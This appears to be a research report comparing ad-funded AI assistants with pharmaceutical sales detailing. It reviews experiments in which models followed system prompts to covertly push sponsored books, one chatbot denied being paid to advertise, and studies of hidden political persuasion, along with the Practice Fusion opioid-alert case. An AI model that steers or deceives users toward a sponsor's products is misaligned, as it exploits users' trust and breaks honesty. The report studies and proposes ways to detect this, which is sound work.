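Suppose experts rate 80% of an assistant's answers as good, and a series of releases lowers that share by 5.8%, to about 75.4%, although no single release looks bad. The first release lowers it to 79.76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual standard of statistical significance, experts would need to grade about 440,000 answers from each version. To detect the whole decline, they would need to grade only about 1,250 answers each from the original and latest versions. A company that always compares a new version with the previous one can therefore miss a decline that it would easily find by comparing the latest version with the original.

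Sales are easy to measure because sellers already record them. New releases of real assistants also bring improvements, which would make a gradual shift towards selling harder to notice.

### What pulls the other way

An operator whose assistant gives bad advice risks losing users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who saw ChatGPT's flattery as manipulation and stopped using it for anything but practical tasks. That hurts a company that wants long conversations, but it may hurt an advertising business less, since practical tasks include shopping.

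People also dislike intrusive ads. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the answer and the ad the same and changed only where the ad appeared. More visible placements tended to be less popular, and when the ad was labelled as sponsored, preferences shifted towards putting it at the end. An operator that cares about user satisfaction therefore has a reason to make ads less noticeable, but that doesn't necessarily make them less influential.

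Subscriptions give the operator a more direct reason to protect quality than advertising does. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising of each plan. Ads make the service less useful, so users pay less for it. But a better service makes its ads more valuable, so even an advertising business has some reason to improve its answers.

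In the model, a company that relies on subscriptions alone may give some people nothing useful. A good cheap plan would tempt its best customers to switch down, and it counts that lost revenue against the plan. For a user who values quality at θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the value to the company after this adjustment is:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of users who value quality at θ or less, and f(θ) is how densely users cluster around θ. If users are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula becomes θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1. The result is negative for the half of potential users below 0.5, so the company offers them no useful service. Advertising revenue can make it worthwhile to serve some of them, which supports OpenAI's argument that ads widen access.

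When a company offers plans with some ads between its free and ad-free plans, it lowers the quality of these middle plans. Premium users then have a worse alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers as a whole better off than no limit or a complete ban.

These incentives protect users only from losses they can see. People in the model choose between plans based on how useful each one is to them, ads included. The model has just one company, so it doesn't test whether competition would help. An ad-free rival such as Anthropic may attract people who distrust advertising. But competition for sales may make advice worse, since the pitches in El and Zou's experiment became less accurate under competition for customers. Competition improves advice if users can judge it, but people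 often ask an assistant about things they can't judge themselves.

### How well the comparison with detailing holds

Each of these pressures has a rough counterpart in detailing:

| Pressure on an AI assistant | Counterpart in detailing | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | A sales presentation that the representative memorises | The doctor knows that a company wrote it |
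| Paid text in what the model reads | The studies a representative brings along | The doctor sees who supplied them |
| Paid ranking of sources | Company-funded courses for doctors | The doctor can more easily look elsewhere |
| Training on sales | Commission | The representative knows what earns it |
| Training on approval | Gifts and friendship | The developer may not intend to charm anyone |
| Tests that keep the version that earns more | Prescription records that show which visits worked | One test can change the advice that everyone gets |

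The closest parallel to a sales visit is an ad format that OpenAI began testing in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, someone who clicks on an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent", which a business pays for. In both cases, the person is talking to a party that has something to sell. The ad format is a little fairer, because the user chooses to start the conversation.

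The comparison with sales representatives is weaker for an AI assistant, because doctors can check a representative's claims against an independent source. A user may treat the assistant as that source, but if its operator takes money from sellers, the assistant is also acting as a salesperson.

Cost is another difference. Representatives are expensive, so drug companies skipped doctors who prescribed little. In Tannenbaum's trial, Javo converted about as many chatting customers as human sales staff did, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. At that price, a company has little reason to skip even people who spend very little.

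A sponsored assistant's influence is easier to study than a drug representative's, which benefits the public. A representative's conversation with a doctor usually leaves no transcript, so researchers have had to infer its effects from prescriptions. An operator can keep its assistant's conversations and ask the model the same question again with the sponsor's payment removed. Outsiders can also repeat the question, but they can't remove the payment.

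## Do people notice commercial steering, and do they follow it?

Commercial steering is a shift in an assistant's advice toward what pays its operator or a sponsor. People often follow it, and most don't notice. In one experiment, 61% of readers chose a sponsored book when a language model promoted it, and only 22% reported any bias. Simply showing the sponsored books first made little difference. Hidden persuasion about politics has worked much less well, partly because people rarely give a chatbot a reason to bring up politics, whereas shoppers ask for recommendations.

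### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored. These books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and a reader who ignored the steering would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

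About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

1. **Search placement:** a search page listed ten books, with two sponsored ones at the top and no label.
2. **Chat placement:** a model found five books for each request and showed the sponsored one first. Every book had its ordinary catalogue description.
3. **Persuasion:** the layout was the same, but the system prompt told the model to write its own descriptions and push the sponsored book strongly, without revealing that it was sponsored.
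4. **Labelled persuasion:** the model still pushed the sponsored book, but readers got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label.
5. **Concealed persuasion:** the system prompt told the model to persuade readers without letting them notice.

Each chat used one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

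| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was only 4.4 percentage points higher with chat placement than with search placement, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −3.9 to 12.7). When the order stayed the same and only the model's instructions and descriptions changed, the share rose by another 34.4 points. Most of the influence therefore came from persuasion, which an operator can choose whether to ask for, rather than from placement in a chat.

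The result also means that sponsors get little from placement alone, so they have a reason to pay for favourable wording. These readers could see five books, but position may matter more in other settings, such as when an assistant answers aloud and might name only one.

The models rarely made false claims to sell sponsored books. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were only three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Instead, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book, almost always praised it, and often linked it to the reader's tastes. They tended to add caveats about the other books or describe them in a flat sentence. Salvi and colleagues found that caveats about the other books best predicted that someone would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions.

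The models chose these tactics during the conversations, so the analysis can't prove which ones worked. It also couldn't test praise properly, because nearly every sponsored book got some. Readers can discount a gushing recommendation, but they would find it hard to spot a model playing down the alternatives, because a dull description of a good book makes the book itself seem dull.

### Who noticed?

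After choosing a book, people said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the assistant or search page had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of these picks that were sponsored, counting everyone who reported no bias as zero.

Most people did not report bias. Among those who did in the persuasion condition, an average of 80.1% of their picks were correct. In the two placement conditions, about 11% reported bias, but their picks were not much better than guesses. Roughly one person in ten may therefore report bias whatever they see, and the 14.6% who reported it in the concealed persuasion condition is only slightly higher. Compared with chat placement, concealed persuasion led 14 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book, but only four more to report bias, a difference that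 could be due to chance.

Hiding the persuasion also made it weaker. The models toned down their personal appeals and wrote fuller descriptions of the other books, and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%.

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, found that people noticed steering much more often. In their experiment, a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 steered people toward one of two products in a hypothetical purchase, and 61% noticed. Favouritism is probably easier to see between two products than among five. The researchers also asked people whether the assistant was trying to influence their choice, and they could answer yes without calling it biased.

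Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of people would have switched products if the assistant had pushed the other one. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who noticed the steering.

The label and warning in the book experiment didn't fully protect readers either. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with them, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The label and warning may have helped, but even a 15.2-point reduction would leave 46% of readers choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

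Only 39.9% of the readers who got the label and warning reported bias, but some of the others may have seen the label and thought that an assistant which openly promotes a book isn't biased. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled and concealed conditions on 9–11 February 2026, about two weeks after the others, so readers weren't randomly assigned between persuasion with and without the label. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, and if the news made people warier of chatbots, the label's own effect may have been even smaller than 5.7 points.

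### Did readers want the books they chose?

Salvi and colleagues offered each reader a choice between the book and a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no statistically significant differences between conditions. They conclude that the models genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have taken the cash.

The test is too crude to establish that, because it detects a loss only if the loss moves a book's value to the reader across the $1 line. If steering leads people to books worth 50 cents less to them, someone who gets a book she values at $4.50 instead of $5 still keeps it, and someone who gets one she values at 30 cents instead of 80 takes the dollar either way. Persuasion could also make a worse book seem more valuable until the person reads it, and Salvi and colleagues didn't ask anyone about the books after reading them.

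The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book (17%) switched to the cash, while five people switched from the cash to the book. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points with chat placement. It fell by only 1.2 points with search placement, which could be chance. People may mind a sponsor's influence more in a chatbot than on a search page, where they are used to it.

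Readers who had seen the label and warning gave up their books about as often as the other persuaded readers. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these readers knew a book was sponsored but didn't use that knowledge to judge the model's arguments for it. The explanation described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may also have put people off in a way that a small label hadn't.

### Free books and obedient models

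Nobody in this experiment spent their own money. The books cost $7.40 on average, and nearly two thirds of the readers preferred a dollar to their book, so few would probably have paid full price. (The researchers had to send money instead of the books, but they learned this only after collecting the data, so everyone chose expecting to get the book.) The 61.2% therefore reflects which books people chose, not how many they would have bought.

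Readers also had little reason to refuse the sponsored book, since it was one of the five closest matches to their request and they didn't have to pay more for it. A traveller offered a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price has a clear reason to refuse. However, a real advertiser would target people likely to want its product, which could make persuasion more effective than it was with randomly chosen books.

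In the persuasion condition, the system prompt told the models to push hard and said that participants had consented to deception. All five models complied, but the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a milder request. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in this condition, so the differences between models could be due to chance.

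### Ads in the middle of other tasks

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put ads into a chatbot's answers to people who mostly weren't shopping. They asked 179 people to try out a chatbot, supposedly to assess its personality, on tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. One group got no ads, a second got ads woven into the answers, and a third got the same ads plus a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

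About half of the people who had the link said they hadn't noticed it. Most people in the groups with ads did notice brands in the answers, but they often took them for ordinary suggestions. Some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. People also rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled ads than with no ads. In one case the chatbot wrote a cover letter for a teacher that praised Canva, a design tool. An applicant who missed this would have advertised Canva to a possible employer.

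When the researchers asked directly about advertising in chatbots, many people called it manipulative or intrusive. No more than four had clicked the link to find out why they were seeing an ad. About 18 had asked the chatbot instead, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

Tang and colleagues had only about 30 people in each combination of model and ad format, and both models are now old, so the exact ratings don't mean much. But the experiment shows why satisfaction is a poor way to detect steering. In Salvi and colleagues' study, readers also rated their experience higher with the persuasive chatbot than with the search page, even though they were no more confident that they had chosen the right book. Doctors also often rate a sales visit as informative without recognising its influence on them.

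### What political persuasion adds

Researchers have studied AI persuasion in politics more thoroughly than in shopping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had prepared for hours and could earn cash prizes. The models changed people's opinions on British policy questions more than any of the human groups did.

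One of these experiments involved real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI model or a professional canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. In the policy conversations, they made about 37 checkable claims each. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. People's sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A shopper who asks about an unfamiliar product has much the same difficulty telling good information from bad.

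All of these people had a conversation with someone trying to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion during everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

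Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a broader three-question scale, the hidden argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason the effect was small is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. But adjusting for this only doubles the effect, to 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, and repeating them didn't seem to help. People whose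 earlier chats had offered the most chances to mention basic income received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views didn't change more.

These results count against the fear that an assistant could gradually change people's opinions by dropping hints. The weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. People also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so an operator that tried this could lose users for very little gain. But the experiment covered only one issue over eight weeks, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive information.

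### From politics to purchases

The main obstacle to hidden political persuasion is that the chatbot has to wait for a relevant topic to come up. This is mostly not a problem in shopping, because someone who asks which suitcase to buy has already raised the topic. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is closer to the shopping case. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to take a positive view with some people and a balanced view with others. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of hints about basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

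Hiding the persuasion also cost much less in the book experiment. Concealed persuasion kept about 40% of the gain that open persuasion had over chat placement:

(40.7 − 26.8) / (61.2 − 26.8) = 0.40

In the basic income experiment, the hidden version had about a tenth of the open version's effect. The two experiments differ too much to compare precisely, but a difference this large fits the idea that persuasion is easier to hide in advice people asked for.

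Political persuasion also has to last until election day, while a shopper can buy something within a minute of reading a recommendation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later, but people had already given away their money by then.

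Finally, a seller can profit from an effect too small to matter in most elections. As an illustration, suppose that steering leads one extra person in every 100 to buy a sponsored product. If 10 million people ask for advice and the operator earns $5 on each sale, it gains:

10,000,000 × 0.01 × $5 = $500,000

None of these experiments followed shoppers over several weeks, so they don't show whether an assistant could slowly build brand loyalty. The basic income result gives some reason to doubt that passing mentions would be enough. But an operator paid for each sale can steer each purchase as the shopper makes it, so it doesn't need to change anyone's lasting preferences.

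## What happens when drug companies fund the software doctors consult?

At least one drug company has used doctors' software to sell opioids. From 2016 to 2019, Practice Fusion, a free medical-records program, showed doctors a pain alert that an opioid maker had paid for and helped design. OpenEvidence, an AI assistant for doctors, also depends on drug companies' money, but it sells them labelled ads and promises that the ads can't affect its answers. Nobody appears to have published a test of that promise.

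### The alert in the medical record

Practice Fusion's main selling point was that it was free for doctors, according to Brouwer (2020). The company made money from advertising and from drug companies that sponsored alerts. An alert is a message that appears while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggests a question, test or treatment for that patient.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, calls the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020). Purdue declined to confirm this at the time.

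The two companies began talking in 2013 and first considered a tool to help doctors check whether a patient was at risk of abusing opioids, but they dropped that idea. By 2015 the drug company was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert that would help sell extended-release opioids, which act for longer than ordinary ones and are more dangerous. The alert's targets included patients who had never taken opioids.

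Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring the drug company 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. The drug company agreed to pay $959,700, so the forecast revenue was about nine to twelve times the price. A Practice Fusion manager told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person. According to the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage doctors to use the company's products.

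The alert went live in July 2016 and had three steps:

1. It encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu.

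The menu had nine entries, including physical therapy, ordinary painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. Another entry was opioid therapy, with "long-acting/extended release" in brackets. The drug company's marketers had asked for the menu to include extended-release opioids.

Suppose a patient comes in with a sprained ankle in March and a bad back in May, and scores 5 each time. The third step would offer the doctor extended-release opioids and physical therapy as equal options. The label of the company's leading product reserved it for pain that needed round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment and that other treatments couldn't adequately control. In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, also advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release versions if they prescribed opioids.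 Staff at both companies read this guideline while designing the alert and left its advice out.

Nothing on the menu was false, and it named no brand. The drug company had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it didn't need the menu to name its product. If the alert put ten more patients on such drugs, about eight would probably take this company's. Evidence that companies pay to promote a whole category of product through AI answers is still mostly experimental, but here a company paid to do this in ordinary software.

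### What the alert did, and what it cost

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared to 97,000 doctors and other health workers during 21 million visits. By the time Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019, it had appeared about 230 million times. The drug company therefore paid roughly $4 per thousand alerts.

Health workers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't, but this doesn't establish how many prescriptions the alerts caused. Pain triggered the alerts, so doctors who treated more patients in pain would have seen more alerts and prescribed more opioids anyway. Practice Fusion told its client in December 2016 that prescribing had shifted towards extended-release drugs since the launch, but other factors could have contributed to that shift.

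The same presentation showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment Practice Fusion had compared. Those patients may have been in worse pain to begin with, so the comparison is a poor test of the drugs. Still, both companies had seen figures that gave them no reason to promote these drugs over the others, and the alert stayed up for more than two years. A lawyer for the drug company had doubts at that meeting and considered pausing the program. The materials gathered for her company's legal review didn't explain the program's commercial purpose.

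In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Just over $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture for taking kickbacks. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations about thirteen more sponsored alerts and about false statements Practice Fusion had made to get its software certified. The total was about 150 times what the opioid maker had paid, though it covered much more than that one deal. *Health care software firm fined 145m in opioid scheme with drug companies* (Mann, 2020) reports that no executives faced prosecution.

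Practice Fusion also had to get an independent body's approval before it ran any more sponsored alerts. Prosecutors later alleged that the company had not given the body adequate access to information and had failed to replace it when it resigned. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 to settle in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

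This is the closest known precedent for an AI assistant that turns from informing to persuading. The product was free, drug companies paid for part of it, and it advised doctors while they were making decisions about a particular patient. Unlike a sales representative, who has to get past the receptionist and whose employer the doctor knows, the alert was already on the screen and looked like part of the medical record.

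Such a scheme would be harder to catch in an AI assistant. Practice Fusion's menu was fixed, so anyone could compare it with the guidelines. A language model writes each answer anew and could favour a drug in slightly different words every time. Even with a fixed menu, the case against Practice Fusion relied heavily on internal emails and presentations. The company had not voluntarily disclosed the scheme, even after prosecutors formally demanded documents about the drug company, according to its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

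### OpenEvidence sells ads beside its answers

In April 2014, someone at Practice Fusion warned a colleague by email that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had "legal implications" that a banner ad didn't. OpenEvidence's business is selling ads, rather than letting sponsors influence clinical decisions.

OpenEvidence answers doctors' plain-language questions with a summary of the medical literature and a list of references. It has licensing deals with publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By October 2026, two thirds of American doctors were using it, by the company's count, and investors valued it at $15 billion, according to Stenlund's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026). The revenue figures below are estimates from Sacra's *OpenEvidence* and *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, and the figures on use at the end of 2025 come from eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’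 Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*.

| Date | Revenue, as a yearly rate | Use |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $7.9 million | not given |
| June 2025 | $50 million | not given |
| End of 2025 | $150 million | over 40% of US doctors; 18 million consultations in December |
| July 2026 | $300 million | two thirds of US doctors by October |

Drug and device companies pay OpenEvidence to show doctors short video ads that match their searches. OpenEvidence can also use its records of what a doctor reads about to tailor ads to her specialty and interests, according to MedCity News (2026). Sacra puts the price at $70 to $150 or more per thousand views, compared with $60 for ChatGPT's first ads and about $4 for Practice Fusion's alerts. OpenAI promised to keep ads out of ChatGPT conversations about health, but OpenEvidence takes only medical questions, so all its ads run alongside them.

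At the end of 2025, these estimates imply about 70 cents of revenue per consultation:

$150 million / 12 months / 18 million consultations = $0.69

That would take about five to ten ad views at Sacra's prices, so doctors may see several ads per consultation, or some advertisers may pay much more. Either way, the company earns more when doctors ask more questions. Michael Robinson, whose firm has invested in OpenEvidence, told MedCity News that more queries mean more advertising space to sell.

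In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises an "impenetrable separation" between ads and answers. The company says that advertisers "cannot and will never" influence the content, that it marks ads clearly, and that the two systems are "fully unconnected". The last claim can't be strictly true if ads match what a doctor searches for, because some information about the search has to reach the ad system. The more important promise, that nothing flows from the ads back to the answers, could still be true.

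The policy also permits "native advertisements", which usually means ads made to resemble the content around them, and the company can change the policy at any time. Practice Fusion's contract shows that a written promise can offer little protection, which is a reason to test OpenEvidence's promise but not evidence that the company has broken it.

Even a perfect separation wouldn't stop industry money from influencing the answers. Drug companies pay for many of the trials that journals publish, and an assistant that summarises those trials faithfully will repeat any bias from their design.

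On 3 December 2026 OpenEvidence moved closer to Practice Fusion's position by offering every American hospital and medical practice a version that works inside their existing records software, with no licence or integration fee (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). This version can use the patient's record, such as several years of blood pressure readings. Six months after its launch at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, more than 60% of questions there used such information. Pennic doesn't say whether this version carries ads. If it does, and if the record helps determine which ads appear, a drug company could again pay to reach a doctor based on the patient she is seeing.

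### The case for free access

OpenEvidence argues that ads let it serve every doctor equally, in small practices as well as wealthy hospitals. UpToDate, an established rival whose articles have named authors, costs $579 a year, according to a review titled *OpenEvidence* by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), a librarian and a library assistant at the University of Toronto. Doctors also need help staying current. In a company press release quoted by eWeek, OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said that keeping up with the ten leading journals and the changes to one specialty's guidelines would take nine hours a day.

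Nina Singh and Michelle Mello accept part of this argument in a medical journal article that Populer's *AI powered CDS in medicine navigating advertising challenges and ethical standards* summarises. They think ads beside a relevant clinical question can influence doctors, and that subscriptions could reduce this risk. But they acknowledge that advertising widens access for doctors whose employers don't pay for subscriptions.

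The argument is strongest when the assistant is compared with what such a doctor would otherwise use. In the 1950s, doctors relied on detail men, the drug companies' sales representatives, because nobody else offered them a quick digest of new drugs. A free assistant that cites several companies' trials and an independent guideline is a better source than a sales representative who brings only studies of her own product, even with a video ad playing next to it. This is true only as long as the answers stay independent of the advertisers.

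EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey* objects to doctors earning continuing education credit on a platform that carries drug ads, a combination EBSCO thought medicine had given up years ago. EBSCO sells a competing product, so it has a commercial reason to object. But the arrangement does resemble that of the postwar years, when the American Medical Association let drug companies pay for doctors' continuing education.

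### Are the answers good, and do they favour advertisers?

Independent assessments of OpenEvidence's quality are mixed. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health tested general-purpose models and specialised medical tools, including OpenEvidence, on three sets of clinical questions, and the medical tools did worse (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). OpenEvidence released three new models in September, so the NYU result describes older versions. Another of its models, Darwin, got every question right on MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

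In July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors in a Stanford-Harvard study had chosen its product more often than all other chatbots combined. The study measured doctors' preferences, and doctors have often rated drug companies' sales visits highly too.

Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence the same question about cervical screening twice, four weeks apart. The first report cited 13 sources and the second 23, while UpToDate's article cited 74. UpToDate also listed its authors and their financial interests, but OpenEvidence gave no equivalent disclosure.

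None of this work tests for commercial steering, and an accuracy test could easily miss it. If two drugs work equally well but one costs ten times as much, an examiner may mark either as correct, so an assistant could get full marks while always naming the advertiser's drug.

Researchers could use the same before-and-after test for OpenEvidence as for ChatGPT's ads, but they would need many answers because OpenEvidence's answers vary even without a change in advertising. Suppose it normally recommends a drug in 50% of answers and an advertising campaign raises this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 1,600 answers from before the campaign and another 1,600 from after it began. People without a verified medical account face a weekly limit on questions, so researchers would probably need doctors' help.

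The evidence on chatbots for patients is almost as thin. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) reviewed research on how companies can shape medical answers and found only two studies of commercial bias or repeated brand choices in health answers for consumers. Neither demonstrated systematic steering. One found language models' answers less commercially biased than ordinary web search. The other found that models kept choosing certain brands but didn't test whether money was the reason. The review wasn't systematic, so it may have missed studies, and two studies are too few to rule out steering across the industry.

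Wójcik and colleagues also point out that researchers who read only a chatbot's answer can miss what appears around it. Two chatbots might use identical words to tell a patient to see a doctor, but if one puts a booking button for its owner's clinic under the advice, it sends more patients there.

### Does slanted advice change care?

Some clinicians fear that patients will arrive at appointments already influenced. In *Advertising and large language models*, Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) expect more patients to ask firmly for branded treatments. Nobody has tested this with paid advice, but a large experiment has tested advice slanted for another reason.

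*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked appointments online with certain doctors, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to a medical chatbot. The comparison covered 11,666 completed visits.

The chatbot attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medication in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned it in 59% of its replies. Chen and colleagues attribute the slant away from drugs and toward tests to developers' fear of liability. A developer might face a lawsuit over a harmful drug recommendation, while patients and the health system pay for unnecessary tests.

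Care moved in the same direction as the advice. Among patients who got the link, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17.1% of them had used the chatbot. If the link made no difference to the rest, the effect on those who did use it was much larger:

4.6 / 0.171 = 27 percentage points fewer with a prescription

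The changes occurred mostly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. These doctors didn't treat their other patients differently, so the influence seems to have come through the patients who had the link.

The experiment compared a slanted chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the slant from the effect of better information. Patients who know more may ask for fewer unnecessary drugs regardless of the chatbot's slant. That explanation fits the fall in prescriptions better than the rise in testing. Chen and colleagues don't claim that patients were better or worse off overall, since some of the prescriptions patients didn't get may have been needed.

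In Sichuan, patients had to relay the advice to a doctor during a visit of about nine minutes, and it still changed what the doctor ordered. OpenEvidence's answers go directly to the prescriber, who is better able than a patient to spot bad advice. But if she misses it, there may be nobody else to catch it before the patient takes the drug.

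## Which signs show that an advisor is starting to persuade?

The most direct sign of persuasion is advice that changes when somebody pays for it. Outsiders usually can't remove the payment to check for this, so they have to look for other signs. The history of detailing and web search suggests seven:

| Sign | In detailing or web search | How to measure it in an assistant | Seen in an assistant? |
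|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for sales | By 1961, nearly all drug firms tied experienced representatives' pay to sales | Read the training score and the test results that decide which version a company releases | Yes, in agents that openly sell for a shop; not known in general-purpose assistants |
| Tracking of individual decisions | Prescription records showed whether a doctor had prescribed after a visit | Find out who receives data on users' purchases, and whether it affects training | Partly: OpenAI receives data on purchases after ad clicks, but advertisers see only totals |
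| Omitted harms | Representatives mentioned serious harms in 5–6% of promotions | Count the drawbacks that answers give for sponsored and unsponsored products | Partly: in the ebook experiment, models tended to add caveats about the books without a sponsor |
| Unrequested mentions | Representatives usually called without an appointment | Count brand names in answers to questions that didn't ask for a product | In experiments, such as a cover letter that praised a design tool |
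| Hidden sponsorship | The search engine OpenText reportedly sold top places in its results | Compare answers with records of who paid | In experiments, and in some tools that AI agents use |
| Fainter labels | Google replaced shaded backgrounds behind ads with small labels | Show people old and new screens and ask them to point out the ads | Not known |
| Loosened promises | Google's founders criticised ad-funded search, then built a company on it | Save dated copies of a company's policies and compare them | Yes: OpenAI once called ads a last resort |

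Sales rewards, tracking and weaker promises can appear before any advice changes, so they may give the earliest warning. But they show only that a company has a motive or the means to persuade. For example, Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that online shops make much less from a visitor who clicks a ChatGPT ad than from one who clicks a Google search ad. That gap gives OpenAI a reason to make its ads sell better, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's answers.

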